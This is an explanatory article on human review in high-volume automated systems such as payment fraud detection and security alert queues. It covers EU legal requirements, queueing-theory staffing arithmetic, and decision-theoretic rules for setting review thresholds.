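# Human Review in High-Volume Automated Systems: Control Against Speed and Cost

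## How high-volume systems decide, and where people come in

In human review, a person examines a decision that software has made or is about to make. This is hardest to arrange in systems that handle more cases than any staff could read, such as fraud filters at payment companies, money-laundering monitoring at banks, and intrusion detection on company networks. A person takes minutes to review a decision that the software makes in a fraction of a second. An organisation that wants people involved has to slow the system down, hire many reviewers, or choose which cases they see, and any way of choosing can leave out important cases.

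The speed of a high-volume system includes both its throughput, the number of cases it handles per unit of time, and its latency, the time between a case arriving and a decision taking effect. Human review can increase latency without reducing throughput. If a bank holds one transfer in a hundred for an hour, those customers wait, but the bank still processes as many transfers a day as before, provided its reviewers keep up.

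### A payment and a sign-in

Suppose a customer uses her bank's app late in the evening to send €900 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's software gathers its data on the transfer, including the amount, the time, the phone she used, her past payments, and the receiving account's history. Many systems first apply fixed rules, such as rejecting any transfer to a listed fraud account. Then a statistical model, fitted to past payments known to be legitimate or fraudulent, converts the data into a risk score, such as 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

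A threshold is the risk score above which the software sends a case to review or blocks it. This bank reviews transfers that score above 0.80 and blocks those above 0.97, so the €900 transfer goes to review. With a score of 0.40, it would have gone through without anyone looking at it. The transfer is now an alert, a case that an automated system flags for a person to examine, and it joins a queue behind other alerts.

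A bank can hold a transfer for review only for a limited time, called the hold window, which is set partly by legal limits on payment time. If the window closes before an analyst has opened the alert, the alert expires, and a default that the bank chose in advance either releases the money or refuses the transfer. An expired alert is therefore decided automatically, even though the software had routed the case to a person.

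The security pipeline works in much the same way. At 03:12 an employee's account signs in from a country where it has never been active and begins copying files. The sign-in service and the file server both write log entries, a central system collects them, and a rule links the two events and assigns a severity score. If the score is low, the system only stores the record. If it is higher, an alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines an organisation's security alerts. For the highest scores, the software may lock the account without waiting for a person. A bank can hold a payment during review, but no one can pause an intrusion, so an alert that waits two hours in the SOC's queue gives the intruder two more hours.

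Systems often select what to examine well before a person is involved. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, note that network security teams have long used sampling, for example logging one packet in every thousand. They also describe how the AI company Anthropic cut the computing overhead of the filters that check its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. A human review team is the last stage of such a cascade, and it is the slowest and usually the most expensive.

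### A million payments a day

A hypothetical payment company processes 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad, is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An analyst needs 10 minutes to review a transaction, and nearly 7,000 more arrive in that time. With 6 hours a day for review, each analyst can check 36 transactions, so reviewing everything would take 1,000,000 ÷ 36, or about 27,800 analysts. They would open 1,999 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

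So the company sets a threshold. Suppose its model flags 2,000 transactions a day, and 400 of these are fraudulent. Precision, the share of alerts that are truly bad, is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Recall, the share of truly bad cases that the system flags, is 400 of the day's 500 frauds, or 80%. The other 1,600 alerts are false positives, or harmless transactions. The 100 frauds that the system misses are false negatives. Lowering the threshold will usually catch more of those 100, but it will also produce more alerts and reduce precision.

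The company now needs 56 analysts instead of 27,800. If it employs 60, its review capacity (the number of cases the available staff can examine in a given period) is 2,160 a day. Its utilisation, which is arriving review work divided by review capacity, is 2,000 ÷ 2,160, or about 93%. This leaves only a small margin, because queues grow steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

### Four places for a person

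A person can approve a case before the system acts on it. The €900 transfer does not leave until an analyst releases it. Approval delays each case by at least ten minutes of reading, plus the wait in the queue. If the company requires approval only for flagged cases, 2,000 of the 1,000,000 daily payments wait.

A person can also review a case afterwards. The payment goes through at once, and an analyst later reviews it and may try to recover the money, freeze an account or report the customer. Monitoring for money laundering works largely this way. A US bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but the money has often moved long before an analyst reads the alert. Later review adds no delay, but it helps only if the harm can be reversed or the case is useful for stopping the next one.

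Random audit means reviewing cases chosen by chance, whatever their score, to estimate the error rate of automated decisions. It adds no latency if the review happens after the decision has taken effect, but it is slow to find rare events. Suppose ten analysts at the example company review 360 randomly chosen payments a day from the 998,000 that its filter let through. If 100 of those 998,000 are frauds, the analysts will find one every four weeks on average. Many organisations use below-threshold testing instead, reviewing a sample of cases that scored just under the threshold. This usually finds more missed cases per hour of work, but it gives no information about frauds with very low scores.

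In the fourth arrangement, a person supervises the whole system. The supervisor watches overall figures, such as the share of payments blocked in the last hour or the number of customer complaints, and can change a threshold or switch the system off. Cases don't wait for the supervisor while the system runs, but stopping it delays all of them.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes between oversight during design, in real time, and in audits after the decision. It considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

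### Why organisations keep people in

One reason is that a model scores only the data it receives, and the fact that settles a case is often missing from those data. The customer sending €900 may be paying the deposit on a flat, which a phone call would confirm. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records conflicting with what an applicant declared. It says such a system should alert an operator and, when necessary, hand over control, but warns that many systems have no mechanism for doing so.

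Accountability is another reason to involve people. Someone has to answer to the customer and the regulator for a frozen account, and that is easier for an organisation if a named employee made or confirmed the decision. The EDPS also warns that adding a person should not become a way to deflect responsibility for what the system does. People are needed for contestability too, because a customer who thinks the bank is wrong must be able to reach somebody with the authority to reverse the decision. The same model with the same data will produce the same score. Finally, the law requires human involvement in some cases.

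### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known duty of human oversight. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text in force since July 2026: providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

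- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

This list does not require a person to approve each case. The article requires that only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on the providers who build a system when dealing with automation bias. They argue that this does not adequately address design and context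 as causes of the bias.

Most of the systems described above fall outside Article 14. The Act lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception holds if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, even when a lender later uses the output in a credit assessment. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, but these are out of scope anyway unless they also assess credit. A tool used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, so a SOC's detection software normally falls outside that high-risk category too. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and the final wording may differ.

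An organisation cannot leave the high-risk class simply by adding a reviewer. Under the draft guidelines, the software's intended purpose decides its classification, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives an example that contrasts with payment fraud. Software that flags applications for public benefits as possibly fraudulent is high-risk, even though a case handler takes over every flagged application, because the flag itself can delay or suspend someone's benefits.

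The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025.

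Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies and has no list of high-risk uses. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Refusing a €20 purchase probably does not affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing their bank account may well.

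A bank can therefore satisfy Article 22 by offering review afterwards, on request, or it can avoid a solely automated decision by having a person review the case first. That person has to exercise judgement. The EDPS, which offers no legal interpretation, observes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

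### Three positions on where the person belongs

Some hold that a person should approve every consequential decision. Wei You Pan's *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, notes that recent reports in the paper counted such sign-off among the key safeguards for financial institutions that deploy AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, does not consider sign-off sufficient. The case for it is that it comes while harm can still be prevented and leaves a person answerable for the outcome. The two-person check on biometric matches is an example. The staffing cost depends on which decisions count as consequential. If one payment in a thousand does, the example company needs 28 analysts.

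Pan thinks oversight should match the risk. He writes that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may deserve human judgement, but an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. He would decide by the effect on the customer, the value at risk, the uncertainty, and whether anyone can undo the action. His argument is partly about money, and he cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one customer-service agent in banking. Srikumar and Nguyen take a similar position on monitoring AI agents. They write that companies currently choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors.

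Others propose that people supervise the system and let it decide individual cases. The market research firm IDC, whose analysis the Cyprus Mail reported, calls this "human-on-the-loop". Employees design, monitor and improve an automated process, look for the causes of its errors and fix them. IDC argues that checking case by case gives a false sense of security, because reviewers who face large volumes tire and miss warnings, and reviewers of a system that has run smoothly for a long time start to approve whatever it produces. IDC expects companies to move to human-on-the-loop gradually. In its survey, 70 to 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept a person in most decisions.

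## Queueing theory: why review becomes the slowest step

When software sends cases to a person, the cases form a queue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, grew out of the design of telephone networks in the early 20th century, and it also applies to a team of fraud analysts. It explains why waits rise steeply once reviewers have little spare time.

A chain of steps can't finish cases faster than its slowest step. In a high-volume system that step is usually review. Alerts increase with the number of cases, and an organisation can rent more computers in minutes but may need months to hire and train reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

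### Little's law

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little published a proof of the formula that now carries his name:

cases waiting = arrival rate × waiting time

All three quantities are averages. If 100 alerts arrive per hour and each waits half an hour, about 50 are waiting at any moment. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that this relationship must hold because an item in the queue is also accumulating waiting time. Suppose three alerts arrive during one hour and wait 10, 20 and 30 minutes, for a total of 60 minutes. Dividing that total by the 60 minutes in the hour gives an average queue of one alert, and dividing it by the three alerts gives an average wait of 20 minutes. Multiplying the arrival rate of three alerts per hour by the average wait of a third of an hour also gives one alert.

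The law is exact for any period that starts and ends with an empty queue, whatever the order of review and even if most alerts arrive in a rush before lunch. Managers can use it to calculate a wait that nobody has measured. If 2,500 alerts are waiting on average and 5,000 arrive each day, the average wait is half a day. But managers can't use the law to forecast how many alerts will be waiting, because that depends on utilisation.

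### One reviewer

The formulas below use ρ (the Greek letter rho) for utilisation. For one reviewer, ρ is the arrival rate times the average review time. If reviews take 10 minutes and 5.4 alerts arrive per hour, the reviewer has 54 minutes of work in every hour, so ρ is 0.9.

In the simplest standard model, alerts arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and the reviewer takes them in order. Review times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones. A new alert first has to wait for any review in progress. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ, and the current review then has a full 10 minutes left on average, because a new alert is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. The alert also has to wait for the alerts ahead of it in the queue. By Little's law, their number is the arrival rate times the average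 wait, so reviewing them takes ρ times the average wait. Therefore

wait = ρ × review time + ρ × wait

and solving for the wait gives

wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × review time

With 10-minute reviews, the average wait is 40 minutes at 80% utilisation, 90 minutes at 90%, 190 minutes at 95% and 990 minutes at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only a tenth to the reviewer's work but makes the wait eleven times as long. At 100% or above, the formula gives no finite average wait.

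Many alerts wait much longer than the average. *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, lecture notes from the Israeli university Technion, presents mathematician John Kingman's result that waiting times near full utilisation roughly follow an exponential distribution. For one reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, about one alert in twelve would therefore wait more than four hours.

### Irregular arrivals and uneven reviews

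Kingman's work also led to an approximation for other patterns of arrivals and review times:

wait ≈ ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²) ÷ 2 × review time

Here cₐ measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and cₛ measures how much review times vary. Each is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both equal 1 in the simple model, so the new factor is 1 and the wait at 90% utilization is still 90 minutes.

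Suppose instead that nine reviews in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55. The average is still 10 minutes, but cₛ² rises to 2.25 and the wait rises to 146 minutes. If alerts also come in bursts, with a cₐ² of 4, the wait is about 281 minutes. If every review takes exactly 10 minutes and arrivals are as in the simple model, the wait is 45 minutes. The approximation is most accurate close to full utilisation.

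A tool that speeds up the typical review can lengthen the queue if it also makes review times more variable. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares tasks that people do by hand with tasks where an AI system writes a draft and a person checks it. In its example, manual tasks take an hour on average and vary little. AI-assisted tasks average 0.85 hours, but some errors get past the check and come back later as long repairs. This raises cₛ², the squared coefficient of variation of task time, from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait is about 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 for the AI-assisted team. The AI-assisted team has the shorter queue only above about 0.76 arrivals per hour, where the manual team is close to its limit and a lower average task time shortens the wait more. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these values to show the effect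 and did not measure them in a workplace.

### Several reviewers sharing a queue

If ten reviewers each have their own queue, one of them can have a backlog while another has nothing to do. A shared queue prevents this. For n reviewers the approximation becomes

wait ≈ chance that all are busy ÷ (n × (1 − ρ)) × (cₐ² + cₛ²) ÷ 2 × review time

If ten reviewers share one queue, with the same 10-minute reviews and ordinary randomness (both coefficients equal to 1), there is a 67% chance that all ten are busy at 90% utilisation. An alert then waits about 7 minutes on average, compared with 90 minutes for a reviewer working alone. The average wait rises to about 17 minutes at 95% utilisation and about 96 minutes at 99%. Sharing cuts the wait by more than nine tenths in each case, but the wait is still about fourteen times as long at 99% as at 90%.

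Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1−ρ) scaling*, note that in the standard model the average number of waiting cases is the chance that all reviewers are busy times ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. At a given utilisation, team size affects this number only through that chance, which can't exceed 1. A large team's queue moves faster because more people take cases from it. Li and Goldberg also proved a bound for much more general arrival and review times that grows in the same way as utilisation approaches 100%, solving a problem that had been open for over fifty years.

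Very large teams can still work closer to full utilisation than small ones. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) reviews the mathematics of systems that run near full utilisation with manageable delays, which is possible if the number of servers grows with the load. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* adds that when arrivals and service times vary more, a team must run at lower utilisation to keep the same quality of service.

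### How many analysts?

Suppose the hypothetical payment company lowers its threshold to catch more fraud, and alerts rise from 2,000 to 5,000 a day. At 10 minutes per alert, an analyst still gets through 36 a day, so the company needs about 139 analysts (5,000 ÷ 36).

A team of exactly 139 can review 5,004 alerts a day, which leaves almost no spare capacity. Even with perfect attendance, the standard model gives an average queue of more than 1,200 alerts, though the queue would take years to reach that level. If one analyst is ill, capacity falls to 4,968 and the backlog grows by 32 alerts a day.

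For 90% utilisation the company needs 139 ÷ 0.9, or about 155 analysts. They can review 5,580 alerts a day, 580 more than arrive. If alerts arrived as smoothly as they do in the model, 145 analysts working the same hours and sharing one queue would keep the average wait under a minute. The other ten are a reserve for illness, training and bad days. The 90% target is a rule of thumb for setting that reserve, and a team of five would need a larger reserve in proportion to its size.

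The result is only as accurate as the 10-minute estimate of review time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of AI in security operations, notes that published SOC estimates vary widely and mostly measure elapsed time, while a staffing model needs hours of work. If an alert waits 50 minutes and takes 10 to review, its elapsed time is an hour, and a manager who uses that hour in the calculation will ask for six times as many analysts as needed.

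### Overload and bursts

Suppose the company's business grows by a fifth and alerts rise with it, to 6,000 a day. The 155 analysts can still review only 5,580, so the backlog grows by 420 alerts a day, reaching 12,600 after thirty days and 25,200 after sixty. If analysts take the oldest alerts first, a new alert must wait for the whole backlog to clear, which takes 2.3 days after the first month and 4.5 days after the second. A flagged payment now takes days, even though the payment software has plenty of capacity throughout.

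The company can hire more reviewers, shorten reviews or send fewer cases to people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes an automatic version of the last option. Its software refers a case to a person when its prediction is too uncertain. When reviewers are short of time, the software allows a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases and the queue stays stable.

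Another possibility is to cap review time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, sets a limit on the review time that reviewers accept per period. Submissions above the cap can take a separate route that involves identity verification. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but identity checks also have limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many submissions take that route.

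The time to recover from a temporary overload is the backlog divided by spare capacity. If alerts double to 10,000 for one day, the 155 analysts finish the day with 4,420 unreviewed. They can clear 580 of these a day on top of the usual 5,000 alerts, so the backlog lasts nearly eight days. With 170 analysts, it would last three and a half. Adding 10% to the staff more than halves the recovery time because it nearly doubles the spare capacity. A team of 139, with room for four extra reviews a day, would need more than three years.

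### Priority queues

Most teams review some alerts out of order. If a fifth of alerts are urgent and a single reviewer at 90% utilisation takes those first, urgent alerts wait about 11 minutes on average and the rest wait about 110. The average over all alerts is still 90 minutes, because the time saved on urgent alerts is added to the wait for the others.

Giving urgent alerts priority also helps them less as more alerts count as urgent. When half are urgent, urgent alerts wait 16 minutes and the rest wait 164. When four fifths are urgent, the waits are 32 and 321 minutes. Priority can reduce the overall average wait only if it favours short reviews, just as letting a shopper with one item go first reduces the average wait at a checkout.

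In an overloaded system, priority determines which alerts never get reviewed. The urgent queue stays short as long as reviewers have enough capacity for the urgent alerts, and the whole backlog builds up among low-priority alerts. If the priority score wrongly ranks a serious case low, that case may wait indefinitely.

### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline such as the bank's hold window changes how the queue behaves. Technion's *Multi-Server Queues* (2005) notes that a queue whose customers have finite patience is always stable, because customers who wait too long leave. Call centres rely on this when callers hang up, and expired alerts have the same effect on an analyst's queue. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, works on this principle.

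For ten reviewers and a 30-minute hold window, the standard model gives an expiry rate of about 0.3% at 90% utilisation and 2.4% at 99%. If alerts exceed capacity by a tenth, about 9.4% expire, nearly all because ten reviewers are receiving enough work for eleven. Expired alerts leave the queue, so it no longer grows forever, and a manager who watches only its length may think the team is coping.

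Overload also delays the cases that do get reviewed. When a large team is overloaded and takes the oldest alert first, the queue grows until the alerts at the front are about to expire. Analysts then spend the day on these alerts, so honest customers whose payments they release have waited almost the full review window.

When reviewers can't reach every alert before its deadline, the default action determines who is harmed. At 6,000 alerts a day, the payment company leaves at least 420 to expire. Suppose 9% of them are fraudulent, the same share as among all alerts. If the default is to release payments, about 38 frauds go through each day, and the loss falls on the victims or on whichever bank has to refund them. If the default is to refuse payments, those 38 frauds are blocked, but so are about 382 honest payments, which harms the customers who made them. Without a deadline, the shortage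 of reviewers would instead delay everyone in the queue.

The choice of default also affects the incentive to fix the problem. A bank that refuses payments by default may notice the harm only through complaints and lost customers, while one that releases them by default and refunds victims sees the losses in its accounts. Releasing also gives criminals a reason to flood the queue with suspicious but harmless payments, so that the fraudulent ones are released before anyone reviews them. In a SOC, the activity behind an unopened alert usually continues by default.

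Lykouris and Weng treat the decision to send a case to review as part of the same problem. In their model of content moderation, a post does harm only while people still view it, and the software's decision stands until a person reviews the post. They criticise fixed thresholds for ignoring how busy reviewers are. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the expected loss from delay, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The algorithm's extra loss over a benchmark with the same review capacity grows with the square root of the longest lifetime of a post, whereas it grows in direct proportion to that lifetime if software decides everything or people review everything. The simplest version assumes that the software knows how harmful each type of post is on average, and all versions assume that reviewers make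 no mistakes.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat the average review time as fixed, but reviewers can speed up when the queue is long. The wait is then shorter than the formulas predict, but the reviews may be less accurate. Bartolucci and Vivo show that skipping checks can be rational, even for a reviewer who is neither tired nor careless. Each minute on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from a missed error will skip more cases as the queue grows. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, and the risk of error at which a reviewer starts to check a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. If missed errors come back as complaints or repairs, handling them uses up some of the time saved.

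Reviewers can also become slower. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) reconstructed one organisation's queue of security flaws awaiting repair. The team stayed at around 110 people, but its capacity fell from about 33 jobs a day to about 14. Anyone planning from headcount alone would have expected far shorter waits.

Gurjar and Camp (2026) write in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* that intrusion alerts often violate the simple model's assumption of independent arrivals at a steady rate, because coordinated campaigns and newly published flaws cause sustained bursts. Real waits are therefore longer than the formula predicts. Kingman's factor captures some of this effect, but it describes irregularity around a constant average. An attack can raise the average arrival rate for hours or days, so delays are longest when the alerts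 are most likely to matter.

One incident can set off many alerts. When forty arrive together, everything behind them waits longer. But if an analyst recognises that they share a cause, reviewing all forty may take 30 minutes instead of the 400 that the staffing arithmetic assumes. Gurjar and Camp describe earlier work that groups alerts by shared features, such as the target address, to find a smaller number of common causes. Expiry also does less harm here, because an analyst who opens any one of the forty may find the intrusion.

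The pooling formula also treats all reviewers as interchangeable, but the real limit is often the few senior people who handle difficult cases. If only two of a SOC's ten analysts can investigate a compromised server, those alerts wait longer than the formula predicts for a team of ten. The formulas also give long-run averages, which a queue near full utilisation approaches only slowly. If a reviewer starts the morning with an empty queue and works at 99% utilisation for a single day, cases will wait far less than 990 minutes. The formulas therefore overstate waits during short peaks, provided that the team starts with an empty queue.

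## Decision theory: what a risk threshold leaves unreviewed

The staffing calculations above take the number of alerts as given. An organisation sets that number through its risk threshold, which also determines how many bad cases go unreviewed. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for setting the threshold. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but much of the evidence about their accuracy comes from reviews, and the threshold limits which cases are reviewed.

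### Rare frauds and false alarms

Suppose the payment company tries a weaker model than the one in the earlier examples. It flags 90% of frauds and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of honest payments. On a day with 500 frauds among 1,000,000 payments, the model flags 450 frauds and 9,995 honest payments, for a total of 10,445 alerts. Its precision is 4.3%, so analysts open about 23 alerts for each fraud they find.

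Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When fraud is rare, precision depends mostly on how often honest payments are flagged. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 8.3%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to network security. Its hypothetical computer installation produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so the paper counts every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. If a detector catches both intrusions and flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000,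 it raises 100 false alarms a day, and 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore such alarms even with time to investigate them all. He based this on studies of industrial plant operators, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

The payment company would need 291 analysts to review 10,445 alerts a day. If it can review only 5,000, it has to raise the threshold. Suppose recall then falls to 70%, an illustrative figure because the real drop depends on the model. The 5,000 alerts would contain 350 frauds, and missed frauds would rise from 50 to 150 a day. Precision would improve to 7%, so a manager who tracks only precision would think the change had gone well.

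### When a review is worth its cost

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. For example, let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and suppose that any wrong decision costs 1 and handing the case to a person costs c. Releasing the payment has an expected cost of p, because it is a mistake only if the payment is fraudulent. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Handing it to a person therefore costs least when p is between c and 1 − c.

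If c is 0.2, the software releases payments with a probability below 0.2, blocks those above 0.8 and refers the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software can apply this rule without the exact probability, as long as it knows which side of each cut-off the payment falls on. Payments at 0.88 and 0.96, for example, are both blocked.

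In practice the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Releasing a fraudulent payment loses its amount, while blocking an honest one annoys a customer. Leaving blocking aside, and assuming that the analyst always decides correctly, a review pays for itself when

probability of fraud × loss > cost of review

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive this rule for bank transfers in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, taking the loss to be the amount sent. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and investigating it and contacting the customer costs €10. Releasing the transfer would lose €100 on average, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate.

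At €10 per review, the €900 transfer from the opening example is worth reviewing if its probability of fraud is above 1.1%. For a €50 payment, the cut-off is 20%. If analysts recognise only some of the frauds they review, the left side of the formula shrinks in proportion and the cut-off rises. Delays to honest customers add to the cost of review, which also raises the cut-off.

Höppner and colleagues stress that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that one in ten payments scored 0.10 must be fraudulent. Many fraud scores only rank payments from least to most suspicious, and a bank that uses them in the formula without calibrating them will set its cut-off in the wrong place.

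### Cut-offs set by staffing

The bank in the opening example reviews transfers that score above 0.80. With calibrated scores, that cut-off would make sense for a €900 transfer only if a review cost €720. More likely, the bank has too few analysts to review every transfer worth reviewing.

Suppose 12,000 of the payment company's daily payments have an expected loss (probability times amount) above €10, and it can review 5,000. It should review the 5,000 with the largest expected losses. If the smallest of these is €30, that becomes the working cut-off, and the other 7,000 payments go through unreviewed although each has an expected loss greater than the €10 cost of a review. Another analyst, doing 36 reviews a day, would prevent nearly €1,080 of expected losses for €360 of work. Where the law requires the monitoring, a cut-off set by staffing can also be illegal. US authorities penalised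 U.S. Bank for capping its money-laundering alerts.

Ranking by expected loss can give a different order from ranking by probability. The expected loss is €24 on a €40 payment with a 60% chance of fraud, and €250 on a €5,000 payment with a 5% chance. An analyst with time for one review will probably find a fraud if she takes the smaller payment, but she will save more money on average with the larger one. If reviews differ in length, the company should rank by expected loss per minute. It also has to decide what counts as a loss, because a ranking in euros puts a €300 fraud that empties a poor customer's account below a €3,000 fraud that a rich customer hardly notices.

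Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove in *A new perspective on classification* that ranking cases by expected payoff is best even if the team doesn't know how many it will get through. Suppose the team is certain to review one case and has a 50% chance of reaching a second, and the two expected losses are €100 and €40. Reviewing the €100 case first prevents €100 + €20 = €120 on average, while the reverse order prevents €40 + €50 = €90. Any list that is out of order has a case with a smaller expected payoff ahead of one with a larger payoff, and swapping the two never makes the result worse.

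They also compared ways of training a model on 14 public datasets, three of them about fraud, simulating a team that could typically handle about 100 cases. A model trained to rank cases by payoff averaged 0.36 on their profit measure, against 0.25 for one trained to rank likely successes first. The payoff model had lower precision among the cases the team would reach, at 61% against 66%. An ordinary classifier had the best average precision over the whole list but the lowest precision among the cases the team would reach, at 50%. A bank that picks its model by overall accuracy may therefore pick one that does poorly on the few cases its analysts open.

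These calculations assume that the company can sort a whole day's payments before choosing which to review. In practice payments arrive one at a time, and an analyst who takes a middling case at noon may have no time for a serious one at four. *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) treats this as a problem of getting the most value from a fixed number of reviews. The right cut-off then depends on how many reviews are left and how much time remains. With ten reviews left, for example, the cut-off should be much higher at noon than five minutes before closing.

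*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for waiting, as Lykouris and Weng do. The same case may then go to a person when the queue is empty but stay with the software when the queue is long.

### Choosing the analyst as well as the case

Chow's rule assigns every review the same fixed cost, but analysts differ and make mistakes. Learning-to-defer methods estimate how likely the software and the person each are to be right, and refer a case when the person is more likely to be. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why these methods were hard to use in fraud work. They needed a human decision on every past case in the training data, but analysts may see only 5% of purchases, and those are not a random sample. The methods also ignored workload, so if one analyst was better than all her colleagues,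 the software would send her every referred case.

Two later projects added workload limits. Each used a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, and simulated analysts whose errors followed a formula. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) used a team of 50 analysts. Its fraud model alone caught 57.9% of frauds at a 5% false-positive rate. Methods were compared by a loss that counted each missed fraud as 1 and each honest applicant refused as about a twentieth. The model alone had a loss of 918. Declining the riskiest 5% automatically and assigning the next riskiest to analysts at random cut the loss to between 746 and 768 with mixed teams. Two methods that predicted each analyst's errors did slightly worse in nearly every setting, although one did better when the analysts were easier to predict.

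Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) had more success with nine synthetic analysts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system, DeCCaF, assigns a whole batch of alerts at once to minimize the expected cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. It reduced that cost by 8.4% on average and clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment.

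The difference may come from the amount of data. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, while FiFAR suggests that its data may have included too few frauds to estimate individual errors well. A real team with high staff turnover would probably face the same shortage. Neither project tested real analysts, so the size of the gain in practice is unknown.

### Cases that stay below the threshold

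A risk threshold misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. A fraudster who controls a customer's usual phone and pays a familiar shop may get a score of 0.01, and no affordable threshold would send that payment to an analyst. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Separate thresholds help if the errors differ between classes in a known way.

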